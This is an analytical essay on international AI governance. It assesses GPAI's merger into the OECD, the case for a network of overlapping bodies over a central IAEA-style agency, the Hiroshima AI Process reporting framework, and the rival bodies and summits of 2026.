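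Wyckoff's phrase "a dearth of useful outputs" seems too harsh if it refers to the amount or quality of the work. For 2023, GPAI's experts planned to continue nine projects and start eight. They proposed, for example, a controlled test of new technologies for public procurement, and a study with a social media company on making its recommendations better for society. Backovsky and Bryson call some of GPAI's work excellent. GPAI seems to have lacked governments that had asked for the work and were ready to use it. The OECD had such governments for its definition and classification of AI systems, and Wyckoff says this drew experts to the OECD.

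### The merger with the OECD

Wyckoff presents the merger as a correction of these faults. He does not mention its immediate cause, the approaching end of GPAI's hosting agreement. According to the GPAI merger plan, the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new one that year and failed, so they extended the old one by six months. A working group, initially of 18 members, then offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The members chose the partnership in March 2024 and announced it in New Delhi in July. The plan does not explain why the earlier talks failed.

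The merger moved control from the centres to a plenary where all members have an equal say. The plenary meets at least twice a year and approves the work programme, and OECD staff draft the reports. The centres in Montreal and Paris, and a newer one in Tokyo, attend as observers. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat's work. Members that do not contribute to that budget pay 20,000 euros a year instead of 54,000. Wyckoff expected regular dues and voluntary payments for particular projects to make GPAI stable and flexible.

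He also expected the merger to settle the partnership's mission. The OECD's Working Party on AI Governance is now part of the partnership, which gives the experts a direct route to the officials who draft OECD standards, much as they had been asking for before the merger.

Some funding problems remain. At the time of the merger, only six members were outside the OECD, so the new fee would raise at most 120,000 euros a year. GPAI therefore depends on a budget that OECD members adopt, so countries such as India and Brazil have an equal say within the partnership but not over its total funds. The centres still rely on national funding.

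Admitting new members may also have become harder. Backovsky and Bryson complain that governments at the Tokyo meeting spent far too long trying, without success, to persuade one member to accept another democracy's application. The rules adopted at that meeting allowed a two-thirds majority to settle such disputes. The merged partnership requires consensus, so a single government can block an applicant.

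### GPAI since 2024

The merged partnership started with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024). The increase from 29 members was largely automatic, because the merger brought in every OECD country that had stayed out of GPAI. Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the total to 46 in February 2026. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* still lists the United States as a member and gives the number of experts as more than 500. It states the annual fee but not the total budget, so it does not show whether the partnership meets Wyckoff's minimum.

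GPAI's output has become more practical, as Wyckoff hoped. When ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI (2026) listed projects on tracking national policies, measuring computing capacity and investment, studying AI agents, and building the policy toolkit that Costa Rica had helped start. Another project was to improve the reporting framework for AI developers under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The toolkit and the OECD study of AI agents have since appeared, and developers have started to report under a second version of the Hiroshima framework, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

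However, most of these projects continue work the OECD was already doing, and their results appear on OECD websites. The three centres told ministers about pilot projects, competitions and events for young people. The independent panel that Canada and France first proposed has not survived. GPAI seems to have become useful largely by lending its name and wider membership to the OECD's programme.

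Some GPAI members have also backed another international AI body. In July 2026, 29 countries, including GPAI members Brazil and Serbia, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The United States had joined GPAI partly to build a coalition against China.

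### How much one case can prove

Wyckoff was not a neutral observer, since he had run the directorate that hosted GPAI and had spent most of his career at the OECD, which absorbed it. He criticises the parts that Canada and France designed but does not ask whether the OECD was a good host, or why some members considered moving the secretariat elsewhere. However, he saw GPAI's problems with money and staff firsthand, and its own documents confirm much of what he says about its funding and mandate.

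Backovsky and Bryson agree with Wyckoff that GPAI's purpose was unclear, but they favour nearly the opposite remedy. They want an international AI body that combines political and technical work under a secretariat with real independence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They do not think the OECD is ready for that role, whereas Wyckoff would build on the OECD and leave policy to governments. GPAI's history does not show which remedy would work better, because GPAI had neither real independence nor a close link to the governments that made policy.

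It also cannot show which fault mattered most, because all three were present in the early years and GPAI had to start work during the pandemic. Even with a clear mission, GPAI might have achieved little without money, and it might have spent any extra money only on more reports that governments ignored.

Correcting any of these faults in 2020 might also have prevented GPAI's founding by driving away a founder, several members or the United States. Canada and France wanted to lead GPAI, so they got the centres. Low contributions helped attract members, and the limit on policy work met an American demand. Wyckoff's advice is therefore most useful to founders who already have political agreement, which Canada and France were still trying to secure.

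## Whether one world body or many should govern AI

Wyckoff thinks that many overlapping bodies should govern AI, and that the United Nations should bring them together without directing them. He made part of this case alone, in his September 2024 Brookings essay on GPAI. He made the rest with Cameron Kerry of Brookings, Joshua Meltzer, then also at Brookings, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

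Brookings and CEPS jointly run the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI). According to Brookings, the forum holds dialogues between outside experts and senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The four authors drew on these meetings. Meta and Microsoft, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI, give money to both institutes. Both institutes say their work is independent of donors.

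### Advice to the UN

In an interim report, a UN advisory body called for a global governance framework for AI. It listed seven layers of work, from scientific consensus to compliance and accountability, and left open whether one institution or a network should do it. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Should the UN govern global AI?*, favoured a network. They considered the UN essential because it can convene more countries than the OECD or the G7 and can help poorer countries gain access to AI. But they did not want it to displace other efforts, and they rejected a single governing body as a goal for the foreseeable future. For now, they suggested joint research on climate change and an international version of an American pilot project that gives researchers data and computing power.

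Wyckoff was blunter in his own essay, published just before a UN summit that September. He urged the UN to act as a convener, use an existing body instead of founding a new one, and value speed and capacity as well as inclusiveness. He wrote that governments created treaty-based organisations after the Second World War, but in this century have relied more on regime complexes, which are sets of partly overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others. He conceded that this arrangement needs coordination and "may introduce some incoherence", but he thought it more agile and harder for any one interest to capture.

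The UN's members went some way towards this position. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the summit, they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. They did not support a proposal for the UN Secretariat to manage a fund for capacity-building (help with skills, data and infrastructure), and they did not take up another for a UN body to coordinate technical standards.

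### The argument for a network

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) makes the case most fully. It starts from how little anyone knows about advanced AI. Developers do not fully understand their own models and were surprised by the quality of the code that language models wrote. Other companies can also change a model after its release by training it further. A treaty that fixed detailed rules could soon miss the main risks, so the paper recommends arrangements that governments can revise quickly with help from industry and researchers.

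Governments also want different things from AI. The United States and China compete to lead in it and treat it as a matter of national security, whereas many poorer countries worry more about going without it. The United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI, but their direct cooperation remained narrow. A body that included every country would have to work within whatever common ground its members shared.

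Smaller groups of similar countries can agree sooner and on more issues. The G7 governments also have legal authority over many of the leading developers. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the G7 had a code of conduct, the White House had voluntary commitments from developers, and 28 countries, including China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

Having several bodies also means that if one stalls, another can continue. The authors accept that some efforts will duplicate others and some will fail, but they see the variety as a set of "natural experiments" in governance. Successful agreements can then spread to more countries, as the OECD Principles did.

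International agreements on AI have a mixed record of spreading to more countries. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the one that followed at the next summit, in Seoul. Natural experiments are also of little use unless someone measures and compares the results, and the paper does not assign anyone that job.

### The internet comparison

Kerry and colleagues model their network partly on the internet. Data can travel between two computers by many routes, so traffic continues when one hub fails. The internet also has no central governing body. A loose group of organisations sets its technical standards, with limited government involvement. One of them, ICANN, manages domain names and became independent of the US government. Kerry took part in that change, first as an official and later as a lawyer.

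The authors acknowledge that AI raises many more public policy questions than the internet's technical infrastructure does, and that the internet spread harmful information and needed security repairs later. They do not discuss another difficulty. The internet's networks can work without a central authority because they share basic protocols and a single system of addresses, and AI policy has nothing so uniform. A blocked data packet can also take another route and arrive unchanged, but when governments fail to agree on a binding rule in one forum, a voluntary code from another is no substitute.

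The authors also appeal to Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its members. Since n bodies can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, 10 bodies have 45 possible links and 20 have 190. By this reasoning, doubling the number of bodies roughly quadruples the opportunities to share information.

Each link also takes officials' time, however, because they have to read one another's drafts and attend one another's meetings. If every pair met twice a year, 10 bodies would hold 90 meetings and 20 would hold 380. The work would grow as fast as the benefits, and each body would have 19 partners to follow instead of nine. Metcalfe's law therefore cannot show that more bodies are better. That depends on whether a typical link is worth the time it takes, and for a small country's ministry many may not be.

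Hubs make coordination easier. If 20 bodies all work through one of them, they need only 19 links. Kerry and colleagues describe the G7 and the OECD secretariat as hubs, so their network is more centralised than Metcalfe's law assumes. These hubs also belong mostly to rich countries.

### From Hiroshima to company reports

The Hiroshima AI Process is the authors' main example of a working network. G7 leaders launched it in May 2023 at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan. The United States and the EU agreed to develop a code of conduct for generative AI, and the White House obtained voluntary commitments from major developers. The G7 built on both to write principles and a code of conduct, which it adopted late that year. The code asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people identify AI-generated content.

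G7 countries then gathered other supportive governments into a Friends Group. Wyckoff counted 53 countries in September 2024. The 2025 paper gives both 49 and 56, which are consistent if the larger figure includes the seven G7 members. By January 2026 the group had 57 countries and one region, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The group adopted an action plan in Tokyo that March, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American advocacy group CAIDP.

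The OECD took on the practical work. In March 2024 the G7 promised a way to monitor the code with the OECD's support, and after a trial that summer the OECD opened a public reporting framework in February 2025. Companies and other organisations describe how they do the following:

- identify and test for risks
- manage those risks and keep their systems secure
- inform the public about their systems
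- assign responsibility internally and handle incidents
- label AI-generated content
- invest in safety research
- make AI benefit society

The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended. The second, from May 2026, mixes tick-boxes with written answers and separates companies that build models from those that build applications or use them.

At the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school reported in both years. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, joined in 2026. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 but 10 in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. A host government's encouragement may therefore matter a great deal. OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. Two of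 them, the French developer Mistral AI and Japan's SoftBank, had no 2026 report on the list.

Bogen and colleagues, who included Kerry and Meltzer but not Wyckoff, studied the first 24 reports. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were mostly general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework had filed a report.

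The new questions have made some answers easier to compare. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 built or deployed AI agents. Twenty of these described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assessed the tools, data and other systems that an agent could access.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but nobody at the OECD checks whether the answers are true. The only penalty is removal from the OECD's list, which the OECD may impose if an organisation gives inaccurate answers or acts contrary to what it reported. The Hiroshima process is good evidence that a small group can act quickly and that other bodies can build on its work, but much weaker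 evidence that companies have become more careful.

### The case for a central authority

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to regulate the most capable AI. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. A similar agency for AI could examine systems directly instead of relying on what developers choose to publish.

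Kerry and colleagues replied in 2024 that bodies like the IAEA took decades to set up and required treaties. The IAEA itself opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but the treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections took effect only in 1970. So a new agency would probably come too late for the current generation of models. Kerry and colleagues do not consider that a long delay is also a reason to start early.

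In 2025 they added that AI, unlike nuclear energy, is a general-purpose technology with uses that people are still discovering. This is a strong argument against one agency for all of AI, but a less persuasive one against an agency that would oversee only the largest models, because few countries have the computers to train them. According to UN panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing that Wyckoff co-signed, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Inspectors would therefore have few sites to visit, but they would need the consent of both countries, which are rivals.

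Others object that a network led by rich countries lacks legitimacy. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Wyckoff answers that a small body can become more inclusive over time, as GPAI did. He and his co-authors also accept that the G7 needs to reach more countries and that poorer countries need better access to standards bodies.

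Countries that join later miss the chance to help write the rules, however, and the Hiroshima process has not always let them participate fully. Only organisations in countries that belonged to the OECD or GPAI, or adhered to the OECD Recommendation, could file reports. Bogen and colleagues found that this excluded organisations in as many as 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were also ineligible.

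The authors have no real answer to the complaint that voluntary networks cannot compel frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. They come closest when they note that G7 countries have jurisdiction over these companies, which leaves compulsion to national law. In 2026 governments were moving away from compulsion. According to Tanner and colleagues, a US executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. A world agency would have faced the same reluctance, since the United States would have had to accept its authority.

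### The summits of 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and invited all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report, but recommended no policies to avoid politicising its evidence. In earlier consultations, governments had ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups had chosen safety. The UN was doing roughly what Wyckoff and his co-authors had suggested, although Guterres still called for a global governance system.

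The dialogue's future is uncertain. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the United States took part only at working level. At an FCAI meeting on 23 July, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was as the conductor of an orchestra. FCAI does not identify its speakers, and although Wyckoff co-signed the published summaries, they are not a record of his own views.

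Meanwhile, China was founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and describes the body as an attempt to shape global governance outside the UN system. Speakers at the FCAI meeting noted the lack of Western members and said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. However, Chinese officials do not take part in FCAI.

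The United States was building its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The coalition had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026.

These bodies fit Wyckoff's description of a regime complex, since some countries belong to both camps. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO and also joined Pax Silica. Indonesia and Laos helped found WAICO and belong to the Hiroshima Friends Group. But overlapping bodies provide insurance only if they pursue compatible aims and share what they learn. Rival powers may instead use them to compete for members, and the result would then be worse than "some incoherence". Several FCAI participants feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

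The G7's own support for the Hiroshima process also looked less certain. Its leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, less than three weeks after the OECD had launched the new reporting framework. They had lunch with AI executives and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts.

One omission does not prove that the G7 has lost interest, and the work continued after the Évian summit. Between June and September, the OECD received the 31 reports it analysed, and it will use reports received by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis. This supports Wyckoff's 2024 argument that permanent institutions give continuity to groups whose presidency changes every year.

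### Anchors and hooks

Governments and companies need to know how the texts from so many bodies fit together. *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft toolkit that the non-profit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, sorts these texts from broad declarations to technical standards. It calls a text an "anchor" if it provides a foundation for other efforts, and a "hook" if it builds on an anchor. The same text can be both. The Hiroshima reporting framework, for example, is an anchor for risk management tools and a hook where it connects with the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

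*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that when FCAI discussed the toolkit in April 2026, participants considered the OECD AI Principles and the OECD's definition of AI among the closest things to a universal anchor. They also warned that the "anchor" label would lose its value if too many texts received it. The group was already sympathetic to the Principles, since all seven of FCAI's governments adhere to them. The toolkit also makes the Principles look fundamental from the start, because it uses them as one of the scales on which it plots other texts.

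Mapping could still reduce the coordination costs that Metcalfe's law leaves out. A company that followed one framework could see which parts of the others it already met, and a small ministry would have fewer documents to compare. But mapping works only among bodies willing to build on one another's texts. Xinhua's account of WAICO's founding agreement refers to the UN Charter but mentions no OECD standard.
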